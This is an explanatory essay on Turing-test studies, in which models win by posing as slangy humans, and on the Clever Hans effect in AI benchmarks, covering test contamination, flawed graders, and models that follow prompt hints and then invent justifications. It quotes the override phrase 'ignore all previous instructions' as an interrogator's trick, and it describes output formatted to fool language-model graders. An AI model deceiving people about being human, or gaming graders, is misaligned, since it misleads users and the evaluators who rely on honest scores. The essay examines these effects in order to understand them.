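Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the short games, typically by asking what the witness did for a living or had been doing that day. In half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and that figure includes questions about the news. (A game could fall into several of these categories.)

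Interrogators based their verdicts mostly on style. Their most common reasons concerned how the witness wrote (27%), such as whether there was a typo, and how the conversation flowed (23%). Some relied on a feeling. One, who was 87% confident, said that GPT-4.5 "had human vibes" while the real person "had human imitation vibes". Another chose ELIZA over a real person, commenting "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile".

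Ignorance was a better clue, and interrogators who picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something "that any AI should know" were among the most accurate. This helps explain why it was useful to give the model the persona of someone who doesn't know much. Turing had similarly expected a machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to pass as human.

Interrogators also did well when they typed nonsense to see how the witness would react, or told it to "ignore all previous instructions", a common trick for making a chatbot drop its role. Few tried either, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. Questions about the weather or human experience were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the models were trained on so much text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

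They conclude that the test now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. In 1950, intelligence may have looked like the main obstacle to passing as a person. Now that computers are good at mathematics and chess, interrogators look for other differences. In UC San Diego's own account, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make rather than by showing how much they knew.

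This also helps to explain how a machine could seem more human than a human. Interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a model can match that idea better than a real person does. (Their strong preference for GPT-4.5 also means that it wasn't quite indistinguishable from people, though whether a better judge could have used the difference is a separate question.)

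Jones and Bergen accept that stylistic choices such as slang and missing apostrophes mattered, but they argue that a model can't pass through superficial tricks alone, even though it might fail for superficial reasons. Every game compares the model directly with a real person, so to pass, it has to seem more human than about half the people it is compared with.

The reply holds if the trick only makes a machine seem plausible. It is weaker if interrogators choose between two plausible witnesses by style, because then the witness with the more convincing style wins. The real people had no instructions about style, and some presumably wrote in full sentences. Jones and Bergen themselves say that people might have done as well as the model if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. If so, much of GPT-4.5's advantage came from the role it played.

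A related objection is that the credit belongs to whoever wrote the prompt. Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into the model so that it needed no prompt. They still consider the dependence on a prompt significant. The basic prompt told the models that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator they were human, but the models didn't work out how. Bergen thinks they could appear human but were not as good at figuring out what that would take.

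### A model that wrote its own part

An experiment in Finland suggests that a newer model can do some of this for itself. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. The researchers told the model about the experiment and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model respond believably. It proposed the role of a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who should seem ordinary rather than intelligent or helpful. The character should hesitate, forget details and sometimes change its mind, and should avoid lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. The researchers used this prompt and added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

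They expected the model to fail because models have much less Finnish text to learn from than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. In May 2026, 36 people completed the experiment, each acting as judge and witness simultaneously. A judge's question went to another participant and to the model, and the judge compared the two answers. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes, although the average judge asked only about five questions.

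In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers scored this as

(17 − 16) ÷ 36 ≈ 0.03

where 0 is chance and 1 would mean that every judge was right. The model had passed by the standard they had set in advance.

Colloquial Finnish misled many judges. In 23 of the 178 question rounds, a judge said that a witness must be human because it wrote the way people speak. The judges were right in 2 of these rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their 10-year-old selves. The person recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The model wrote, in casual Finnish with a comma missing, not to worry so much about what other people think. The judge chose the model as the human because of its style.

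The study is too small to show that Finns can't identify the model. Among the 33 judges who reached a decision, 52% were right, but the 95% margin of error is about 17 points, so their true accuracy could be as high as two in three. The experiment also had no weak opponent like ELIZA to show that the judges could recognise an obvious machine. There is some indirect evidence that they weren't just guessing. Judgements based on language were wrong significantly more often than right, while those based on memories, tastes and feelings were right slightly more often than wrong. Matching the length of the human's answer may have helped the model by removing a possible clue.

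Even so, the result counts against the idea that models pass only when interrogators are short of time. It also weakens Bergen's point, because ChatGPT 5.2 described a convincing character when the researchers asked for one. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers asked ChatGPT 5.2 to plan the role before playing it, while the earlier models had to start immediately.

### What the wins say about reasoning

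The results give reasons not to treat the win rate as a measure of reasoning. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games without the persona and 73% with it, but the persona didn't improve its reasoning. If anything, it made the model show less of its ability. ELIZA, which matches key words and doesn't reason, did about as well as GPT-4o, though a measure of reasoning should have separated the two easily.

Few interrogators tested reasoning. If the games that tested knowledge or reasoning were spread evenly, GPT-4.5 with its persona faced such questions in about 30 of its 254 games, and some of those questions were about the news. In the earlier two-party experiment, Jones and Bergen found that interrogators who asked about logic or mathematics were right 78% of the time. Harder questions may expose a machine more often, but the researchers didn't assign questions at random, so better interrogators may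 have chosen the harder ones. The persona also lets a model answer "no idea" to any problem it can't solve, because that answer is plausible from a 19-year-old who doesn't know much.

The wins show that models can follow a conversation, stay in character and respond sensibly to unscripted remarks. This takes some inference, but mostly the single-step kind needed to answer a question about one's weekend. A short chat doesn't require comparing two chains of causes, carrying out a long plan or finding a mistake in one's own argument.

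Reasoning about other people's beliefs is a partial exception. For a model to pass as human, either the model or the people prompting it must work out what interrogators believe about machines and act against those beliefs. In the American experiments, the researchers did much of this when they chose the persona. In Finland, ChatGPT 5.2 did it when it advised against lists and constant agreement, which people associate with chatbots. This is only modest evidence of higher-order reasoning, because the model may have learned the advice from published descriptions of earlier Turing tests.

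The results also apply only to text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversations, and human judges were correct about 73% of the time. Judges may also be harder to fool on subjects they know well. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which a model got the facts and slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Jones and Bergen want games lasting an hour or more, with experts in AI or psychology as interrogators, rewards for correct answers and a chance to practise with feedback.

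## Are the models truly indistinguishable, or do judges miss the differences?

A judge may fail to identify a machine because its text contains no clue to its source, which Zhao and colleagues call a failure of encoding, or because the judge overlooks the clues, which they call a failure of readout. An ordinary Turing test can't separate the two, since both produce the same wrong guess. Researchers can prove that a clue exists by finding it, but they can't easily prove that none exists, because somebody may find one later.

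### Encoding and readout

Zhao and colleagues collected answers to eight of the Strange Stories from people and from GPT-4 and GPT-5. They paired each machine answer with a human answer to the same story and showed the pairs to 3,824 people, each of whom made one choice. Some had to pick the human answer, and others had to pick the machine's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged, each comparing answers from its own generation with human ones.

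To find out whether the texts contained clues, the researchers measured 12 features of each answer, such as length, typos, punctuation and repetition. They fitted a simple statistical model to predict which answer in a pair was human. It was right for 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs. An ideal judge's accuracy is ½ + ½D, so 92.5% accuracy on such pairs implies a D of at least about 0.85. If the texts were truly indistinguishable, D would be zero.

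The researchers measured the judges' performance with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which expresses how well someone tells two things apart, whatever their preference for one of the buttons. When the task is to pick the human answer, it is

d′ = z(share who say "first" when the human answer is first) − z(share who say "first" when it is second)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means the judges can't tell the answers apart, and a negative d′ means they tend to pick the wrong one.

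| Judges and task | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People picking the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| People picking the AI answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| GPT model picking the human answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| GPT model picking the AI answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |

By this definition, if judges don't favour either position, their share of correct choices is the area under the bell curve below d′ ÷ 2. So people picking the human answer were right about 71% of the time against GPT-4 and 55% against GPT-5, while GPT-5 as a judge was right about 84% of the time. These conversions are approximate because the researchers calculated d′ separately for each pair, from only four judgements in each order. They also adjusted extreme scores. With the usual form of that adjustment, even a judge who made no mistakes would get a d′ of only 2.56, so GPT-5's real accuracy was probably closer to 90%.

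The clues that distinguish a model's answers from a person's became only slightly weaker between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but people became much worse at using them. GPT-4 had written longer answers than people did, and many judges still relied on length even though GPT-5's answers weren't longer. The best clues were now GPT-5's denser punctuation and lack of typos. People who often used chatbots were better at picking out GPT-5's answer and gave more weight to the right features.

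Another sign that the judges missed something is that their accuracy depended on which answer they were asked to find. Given one human answer and one from GPT-5, people were right about 65% of the time when asked for GPT-5's answer and only 55% when asked for the human one. Identifying either answer also identifies the other, and the texts were the same, so the gap in accuracy must come from how people read them.

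GPT-5 therefore failed the strictest standard of indistinguishability, but nobody had asked it to write like a person. A persona prompt that called for typos and fewer commas might have removed the clearest clues. The result also concerns only style, because the researchers excluded answers that didn't earn full marks. GPT-4 earned full marks on 119 of 120 answers and GPT-5 on all 120, compared with 295 of 400 human answers in the first dataset. If the researchers had kept the weaker answers, judges could have spotted the machine partly by its better reasoning about other people's thoughts.

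### Reading transcripts and asking questions

In a larger project, software also detected differences that people missed, although its advantage was less general. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human and 10 AI judges, reported in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). These covered three language tasks (captioning pictures, associating words and conversing) and three visual ones, such as naming the main colour of an image. In most tests, the judge saw a single answer or transcript and had to say whether it came from a person or a machine.

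The project's manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, combines the results in a detectability score:

detectability = ½ × (share of human answers called human + share of machine answers called machine)

Judges correctly identified human contributions to conversations 66% of the time and machine contributions 47% of the time, an average score of about 0.57, where 0.5 means they can't tell the difference. Captions also scored 0.57, and word associations scored 0.53. Judges labelled conversations between two people as human 64% of the time, and conversations between two copies of Blenderbot, an older chatbot, as human 67% of the time.

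The AI judges were simple classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into groups. For captions, the classifier recognised 72% of the human answers and 83% of the machine ones, a score of 0.78. In the conversation task, it scored 0.66 from single sentences, even though people had read the whole exchange. But the classifiers had trained on far more examples than people saw. When Zhang and colleagues limited them to the number of examples people received in a practice session, the classifiers did worse than people on captions and about equally well on conversations. The classifiers also did slightly worse than people on sentences from a chatbot that was missing from their training. Evidently, much of what they had learned was specific to particular models.

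Judges who practised on a series of trials with feedback improved, but not by a statistically significant amount. Thirty-three AI experts recognised machine answers more often than other people did, but were no better at recognising human ones. Doubling the length of the transcripts made little difference.

Letting judges ask their own questions made a much larger difference. In a live version with GPT-3.5 Turbo and up to 20 exchanges, judges identified the machine every time. Some of that success came from clues unrelated to reasoning, such as reply times or the model identifying itself as an AI when it declined an unsafe question. Zhang and colleagues then ran 188 trials with Llama 3, an open model from Meta, after disabling its safeguards. The 28 judges now made mistakes, but fewer as the number of exchanges rose.

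All the language models in these tests are old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models could do. The comparison between judges who only read and judges who ask questions is more useful, because it suggests that judges miss much of the evidence when they can't follow up on an answer. The captions also show that how well a model imitates people may have little to do with its ability. The model GIT scored higher than BLIP on the usual measures of caption quality, but BLIP fooled more people.

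### Imitating a particular person

A machine that can pass as human may still fail to pass as a specific person the judge knows. In November 2026, *Who are you?* proposed a Personal Imitation Game based on this distinction. An interrogator chats with a friend, called the target, and with an impersonator who pretends to be that friend. They have ten minutes to discuss a problem such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid personal questions unrelated to the topic, because a question like "What did you give me for my birthday?" would immediately expose the impersonator. In the all-human games, a correct guess earned the interrogator and the target $5 each, and a wrong one earned the impersonator $10.

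Even when no machine was involved, interrogators in ten groups of friends identified the target in 17 of 30 games, which is not distinguishable from chance.

The researchers then built an impersonator of the lead author with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model. It drew on an archive of 434,085 messages to and from him, a personality test and a 2,400-word autobiography. In ten games it played against one of his friends, who was also imitating him, and interrogators chose the machine seven times. In 20 games it played against the author himself, and interrogators again chose the machine seven times. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The interrogators didn't know that a machine was playing, although 6 of the 20 said afterwards they had suspected one.

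The machine often overdid the author's style. One friend complained that it used too many emojis, and another noticed that it had used "Yo bruh" three times in the same way. Other clues were less superficial. One interrogator called the machine incompetent and became suspicious when it didn't argue back, and another thought the real author would have been more active in solving the problem. The model had been prompted to stay on topic, which may partly explain its behavior.

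The game tests identity more strictly than an ordinary Turing test does, but it doesn't clearly test reasoning more strictly. If friends can't reliably recognise each other in a ten-minute conversation about an elephant, a machine can pass without reproducing how anyone thinks. The game would be more informative with longer tasks on which friends do recognise each other.

### The rules of a famous bet

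The best-known plan for a longer test comes from a bet between Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects a machine to pass by the end of 2029, and Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur who doesn't. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the money goes to the winner's chosen charity. Each man, or someone representing his views, sits on a three-person committee, and the two choose the third member together. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation.

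Each judge interviews the computer and each foil by text for two hours. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours for one trial. The foils may not have any machine enhancement of their intelligence, including help from an outside computer. All four candidates try to seem human, and they may invent their life stories. The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
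- Its median rank is at least as high as those of two of the three foils, after each judge has ranked all four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

Suppose the judges rank the computer 3, 2 and 3, so its median is 3. If the foils' medians are 4, 2 and 1, the computer meets the ranking condition because it matches or beats two of them. It would fail if two foils had higher medians, even if every judge had decided it was human.

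With only three judges, luck strongly affects the result. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet the ranking condition in about 56% of trials (36 in 64). So an indistinguishable machine could easily fail one trial, and a slightly distinguishable one could pass. Kurzweil requires at least three trials in a session but doesn't specify how many the computer has to pass.

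The two-hour interviews allow much harder questions than a five-minute chat. Whether the judges would ask them depends on whom the committee appoints, and it doesn't have to choose experts. The rules also allow an invented life story, so a model could pose as someone who knows very little.

### Two hours and a hundred hours

A model might pass a two-hour test long before it could pass a 100-hour one. In two hours, a judge can set only problems that a person could solve in minutes, and the model may already have learned much of what it needs for these in training. In 100 hours, she can teach both witnesses something new and see whether they get better at it. She might invent a board game on Monday, play it with them all week, and change one rule on Thursday. A person would improve with practice and then adapt to the new rule. A model with frozen weights would have to work from the record of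 earlier games, and might repeat a mistake on Friday that it had made on Tuesday.

The amount of text wouldn't be the main obstacle. If somebody is always typing at 40 words a minute, 100 hours produce

100 × 60 × 40 = 240,000 words

which is roughly 320,000 tokens. Even Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million tokens at once. What matters is whether a model can build up a skill from text in its context as a person builds one up through practice, or whether that requires a system whose weights change with use. If it does, a model of today's design could pass Kurzweil's test and still be a major invention away from passing the longer one.

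There is a reasonable argument that a few hours of questioning could be enough. An expert who is free to choose any problem can cover a wide range of abilities in that time, and a large project consists mostly of shorter steps, so a machine that answered her questions successfully might also manage a year's work if it kept good notes. The two sides disagree about what long work involves. The shorter test is a fair sample of long work if that work is mainly a series of short tasks joined by notes, but not if the worker has to develop a new understanding of the problem along the way.

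No experiment has come close to settling this question. Even the long Finnish games contained only a handful of questions each. A test that could settle it needs many questions that build on one another, and judges willing to spend weeks asking them.

### Which changes would test reasoning

Many ways of making the test stricter would mostly help judges detect differences in style. Paying judges for correct answers makes them more attentive, but they may focus on stylistic details such as punctuation. Giving judges feedback or using AI judges has the same limitation. If a classifier identifies a model by its punctuation, the developer can change the punctuation without affecting how the model reasons. Experience with chatbots helps judges recognise chatbots' habits, but it doesn't qualify them to assess a proof or a diagnosis.

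A judge who knows the subject and has time to follow up can test reasoning. A mathematics teacher might show both witnesses a faulty proof and ask which line fails. She could then change an assumption so that the line becomes valid, and ask whether the conclusion now follows. The rules must require both witnesses to attempt the problem, or a machine could use its persona as an excuse to avoid it.

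The organisers could also reduce the influence of style by having an editor rewrite every answer in the same plain prose and release all the answers after the same delay. The judge would then have to rely almost entirely on the content. But a machine might stand out by being right too often, as the GPT models would have done on the Strange Stories.

To avoid this problem, the judge could mark the answers without knowing who wrote them, instead of trying to identify the human. The organisers could then compare the marks given to humans and models. This would be an ordinary exam with anonymous candidates, but it would test reasoning more directly than an imitation game does.

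### Giving up imitation as the yardstick

Some researchers want to stop using human imitation as a measure of progress. In *The next Turing tests*, an August 2026 Policy Forum article in *Science*, Hernandez-Orallo, Collins and colleagues propose building evaluation around diversity, partnership and systemicity. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, explains these terms.

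Diversity concerns whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. It replaces the idea that AI advances along a single scale to the human level and beyond. Partnership concerns whether working with AI strengthens people's own thinking and creativity, or makes them dependent and less skilled. Systemicity concerns the effects on society, including people who never use the system. A tutoring program might explain algebra well (diversity), leave its pupils unable to work without it (partnership), and widen the gap between schools that can afford it and schools that can't (systemicity).

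The lead author has long held part of this view. Hernández-Orallo (2020) recalls arguing in 2000 for intelligence tests that were "non-Boolean, factorial, non-anthropomorphic, computational and meaningful". Such tests would give more than a pass or a fail, measure separate abilities, and not take humans as their standard.

The proposal is useful for deciding whether to introduce AI in a hospital or a school, but less useful for finding out whether models reason as well as people do. Partnership and systemicity measure the consequences of using a system, which don't show how well it reasons. A pocket calculator can be a good partner without reasoning at all, and people can end up worse off from using a system that reasons very well.

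Diversity comes closer, because a profile of abilities could show that a model finds errors in proofs better than most mathematicians but plans a three-month project worse than an ordinary manager. But calling either result "human level" also requires knowing which people took the same test, how long they had and what tools they could use, and the three standpoints don't establish any of this. They also don't determine how many weaknesses a reasoner can have before the description no longer fits.

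Defenders of the proposal can reply that this is deliberate, since they reject the single scale of intelligence that the phrase "human level" assumes. That is a good reason not to reduce intelligence to one score. But even without such a scale, one can ask whether a model solves a particular kind of unfamiliar problem as well as a person does. King's E-Lab's *From Imitation to Insight*, an account of a Cambridge conference on the same theme, leaves room for that narrower question by calling for tests of how systems learn and reason as well as how they affect people.

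## What is the Clever Hans effect, and where has it been found in language models?

An exam with anonymous candidates removes style from the comparison, but a candidate can still get the right answers without the ability being tested. Psychologists call this the Clever Hans effect, after a Berlin horse that became famous in 1904 for seeming to do arithmetic. Experiments like those that exposed the horse's method can also be used to test language models.

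### A horse that did fractions

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. Visitors saw Hans answer questions by tapping his right forefoot, as Pfungst (1911) describes in *Clever Hans*. When asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. For the factors of 28, he tapped 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28. He also seemed to read German, know the calendar and recognise musical notes, and experienced educators compared him to a child of 13 or 14.

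Von Osten charged no fee, and Hans also answered other people when his master was away, so fraud seemed unlikely. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager, looked for signals from von Osten. Different members watched his head, his eyes and each of his hands, but none noticed any. The commission concluded that he used no tricks and also ruled out unintentional signals of any familiar kind. One member, the psychologist Carl Stumpf, then began a longer investigation, and his colleague Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments.

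### Removing one cue at a time

If Hans worked out the answers himself, it shouldn't have mattered whether the questioner knew them. To test this, Pfungst alternated questions the questioner knew the answer to with questions nobody present knew the answer to, so that tiredness or stubbornness couldn't explain any difference in Hans's accuracy. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number to Hans and Pfungst whispered another, so only the horse heard both.

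| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 100% of 14 | 0% of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 94% of 31 | 10% of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 100% of 8 | 0% of 8 |

Hans was evidently getting the answers from people. To find out how, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered 6% of 35 questions correctly when he couldn't see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort couldn't explain his failures.

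In an earlier attempt at this test, von Osten allowed only small blinders, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round them. Hans got 72% of those 39 right. If Pfungst had counted them as trials in which Hans couldn't see the questioner, Hans would have scored about 53% without seeing him, and would have seemed not to need visual cues.

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads slightly without realising it, and Hans stopped about 0.3 seconds later. Questioners leaned further forward when the number was large, which made Hans tap faster. His admirers had taken the faster tapping as a sign of intelligence.

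Pfungst then gave the cue on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until Hans had tapped 20 times, and he got 14 for 3 plus 4 in the same way. Hans even began tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note. Pfungst had now shown both that Hans failed the same problems without the cue and that Hans followed the cue to wrong answers, which together left less room for doubt than either result alone.

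### Cues open to a language model

Hans watched his questioner's head for cues. A language model that receives only text can instead use regularities in a dataset, test items it remembers from training, hints in the prompt, and flaws in the grader.

Researchers first showed that language models exploit regularities in datasets by studying older models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018 and users trained further for each task. *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024) recounts a 2019 study by Niven and Kao, who found that BERT exploited words such as "not" on a test of argument comprehension. These words appeared more often in one kind of answer, and models did badly once Niven and Kao changed the items to remove this advantage. Kavumba and colleagues (2019) found that BERT used the word "a" to choose answers on COPA, a test of everyday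 cause and effect. McCoy and colleagues (2019) found that models of this type tended to accept that one sentence followed from another that contained the same words. Such a model would conclude from "the cat near the dog slept" that the dog slept.

BERT is far weaker than current models, but newer tests can have similar faults. Pacchiardi and colleagues examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), covering subjects from legal reasoning to metaphor. They trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answer, mostly by counting words and pairs of words in the question. The classifiers couldn't reason, but they did much better than chance on several of the benchmarks, though no better than chance on others.

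*Chimera* (2025) ran a test closer to Pfungst's blinders, asking models questions about pictures without showing them the pictures. Open models, especially smaller ones, could still get some answers from the wording of the questions and options. The paper estimates the effect at about 15%.

Contamination, where a model remembers test items, is a problem for current models too. SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard test of programming, contains 500 problems from public software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and writes a correction, which hidden tests check. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. Each model could reproduce the original programmer's correction or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did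 this for one problem when given only its identification number.

OpenAI also checked 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", but the problem description didn't mention that name, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Unlike contamination, which raises scores, these flaws lower them. The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 found difficult. Still, at least 82 problems were flawed, or about 16% of all 500. A model that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

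The two faults interact. If a test requires a name that nobody could work out from the description, a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage over one that only reasons well. In one case, GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced the required name. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, so an extra point near the top of the scale may reflect better memory rather than better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

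Hints in the prompt are the closest equivalent to von Osten's head movements, because the questioner gives away the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that if a prompt says a famous professor favours option C, models tend to choose C whether or not it is correct, and then invent a justification. A wrong hint can lead a model to a wrong answer, just as Pfungst led the horse to one by staying bent until it had tapped 20. The 2026 paper also reports that models trained on arithmetic puzzles in which certain numbers were strongly related to the answer skipped more steps when those numbers appeared.

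A flawed grader can give credit for a bad answer. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, describes a program that gave the same output to every instruction. Its creators formatted the output to mislead the language models acting as graders, and it fooled even advanced ones such as GPT-4 about 80% of the time. Tests that grade code can also be too lenient, which is the opposite of the mistake made by the test that demanded "get_annotation". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew its recommendation after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, including some whose tests check so little that an incomplete solution can pass. Human reviewers considered such weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and OpenAI's automated reviewers did so in 4.1%.

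### How much a single word can be worth

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, and the word "never" appears in one of the answers to 600 of them. In 450 of those questions "never" is in the correct answer, and in 150 it is in the wrong one. A program that always picks the answer with "never", and guesses when the word is absent, can expect to score

(450 + 400 × ½) ÷ 1,000 = 65%

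without understanding a single question. Pacchiardi and colleagues adjust such scores for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.65 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.30

A kappa of 0 means the program does no better than guessing, and 1 means it makes no mistakes. Pacchiardi and colleagues highlighted the benchmarks on which their classifiers scored above 0.2, so they would have highlighted this invented test.

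The authors of the test can remove the advantage by adding a mirrored version of each of the 600 questions. The mirrored version keeps "never" in the same answer but changes the facts so that the other answer is correct. The word now appears in 1,200 questions and marks the correct answer in 450 + 150 = 600 of them. The program's expected score falls to

(600 + 400 × ½) ÷ 1,600 = 50%

which is no better than guessing.

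A test's questions can also be one-sided. For example, asking a model whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash tests whether it realises that the car has to get there too. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) warns that if every question in a test depends on a hidden constraint like this, a model can score well by always choosing the answer that would satisfy such a constraint. The test also needs questions in which the constraint doesn't apply, such as whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a sponge.

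### Finding a cue and showing that a model used it

A cue in a benchmark shows that a model could have scored well without reasoning, but not that it did. Similarly, a student who does well on an exam in which the longest answer is usually correct may have done so because she knows the subject. In the invented test, a model that relied on the word "never" would get the same total score as a model that reasoned its way to the right answer on 65% of the questions containing the word and 65% of those without it.

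| Questions | Model that follows "never" | Model that reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 450 where "never" is in the correct answer | 100% | 65% |
| 150 where "never" is in the wrong answer | 0% | 65% |
| 400 without "never" | 50% | 65% |
| All 1,000 | 65% | 65% |
| All 1,600, with mirrored questions | 50% | 65% |

The difference appears only when somebody separates the questions or adds mirrored ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues separated the questions by whether the simple classifier had predicted their answers correctly, then compared each of 44 models' scores on the two groups. Some models did better on the predictable questions, which suggests that they used the same patterns as the classifier. But some cases showed little or no gap even though the classifier did well, and others showed a large gap even though it did badly. Pacchiardi and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. Even a clear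 gap would leave some doubt, because the predictable questions might also be easier for a model that reasons.

People made similar mistakes about Hans. Some critics were sure that von Osten signalled with his slouch hat, and others that he did it by reaching into the pocket where he kept the carrots. Hans could see both, but he also answered a questioner who was usually bareheaded, and he didn't react to hand movements when Pfungst tested them. The best evidence that a model relies on a cue is that its answers change when researchers change the cue.

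Researchers can also plant a cue, so they know exactly what to look for. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) made each mathematics problem's number in a list the same as its answer, then trained a small model on the problems with reinforcement learning. Failing to find a cue is weaker evidence, because observers can miss one, as the thirteen people who watched von Osten did.

### What a benchmark score can show

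Fodor argues that high benchmark scores can't show that a model is generally competent. One reason is that developers build their models to do well on well-known benchmarks, whose questions often end up in the training data. He compares this to coaching people for an IQ test, which raises their scores but makes those scores a worse guide to how they will do at other tasks. He cites a study in which GPT-4 answered 65% of publicly available physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones. (The new questions may also have been harder for other reasons.)

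His other main reason would apply even if the questions were new. We use exams to assess people because we know roughly what else a person who passes them can do. A chess program plays better than any human but can't do anything else, so we can't assume a task measures general ability in a machine just because it does in people. Fodor wants evidence that scores predict performance on useful tasks outside the benchmark, and he says few benchmarks provide it.

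Fodor finds a sign of this difference in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Human experts did four times as well as non-experts on the hardest questions, but only twice as well on the easier ones. Language models did about equally well on both. Fodor thinks the models were probably answering in a different way from people, and perhaps relying on superficial rules. The result is better evidence that they answer differently than that their rules are superficial, because a reliable method can also work equally well on easy and hard questions, as a calculator's does on short and long sums.

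High scores are more convincing when they come from many different tests. The word "not" might be a useful cue when a model judges arguments, but it wouldn't help the model repair a program or solve a physics problem. If a model does well on law, physics and programming questions by different authors, cues can explain all of its scores only if each test contains a suitable one. General ability would be a simpler explanation. Fodor could answer that developers prepare their models for all the famous benchmarks, so the scores may rise together without any gain in general ability. That objection is much weaker for private questions written after the model was trained. Good results on many such tests would be strong evidence of broad competence, especially if they also predicted how well the model did at real work.

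Fodor is therefore right that a benchmark score alone doesn't show general competence, but this doesn't mean that models lack it. His evidence for that stronger claim comes mainly from experiments in which models failed after researchers reworded or altered a problem. Most of those experiments tested models older than today's reasoning models. In February 2025, Fodor acknowledged that researchers hadn't yet had time to evaluate reasoning models properly, though he doubted that these models would do much better.

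### Why the horse's failure doesn't settle the matter

Hans relied on people's movements for nearly everything he seemed to know, so when his view of the questioner was blocked, his apparent arithmetic, reading and musical knowledge all disappeared. Language models have no such single cue. One model may have memorized the answers to a programming test, follow a professor's hint in a quiz, and still solve an unfamiliar geometry problem by reasoning. Researchers have to test each kind of task separately and repeat the tests for each new model.

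Pfungst wrote that nobody had yet proved that animals form concepts, but he refused to rule it out for the species closest to humans. Other animals have since passed tests designed to exclude the Clever Hans effect. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues tested Rico, a border collie whose owners said he knew more than 200 words. They put the objects in a different room from the owner, so that the owner couldn't accidentally point to the right one, and Rico still fetched 37 out of 40 correctly.

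A language model's result may also fall between Hans's and Rico's. If its score drops from 90% to 80% when researchers remove a cue, it probably used the cue for some of its answers, unless the change also made the questions harder. But the cue can't explain the 80% it still gets right.

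## Does the models' reasoning hold up when problems are altered or new?

Perturbation tests change details of a problem, such as its names and numbers. A model that can reason through the problem should still solve it, while one that relies on a surface cue or a remembered answer should do worse, as Hans did when he couldn't see the questioner. A harder test uses a kind of problem that didn't exist when developers trained the model. In 2024 a single irrelevant detail often misled even the best models, and in early 2025 they could solve hardly any of the puzzles in a new reasoning test. Models have since become much better at both, though some weaknesses remain.

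### Five small kiwis

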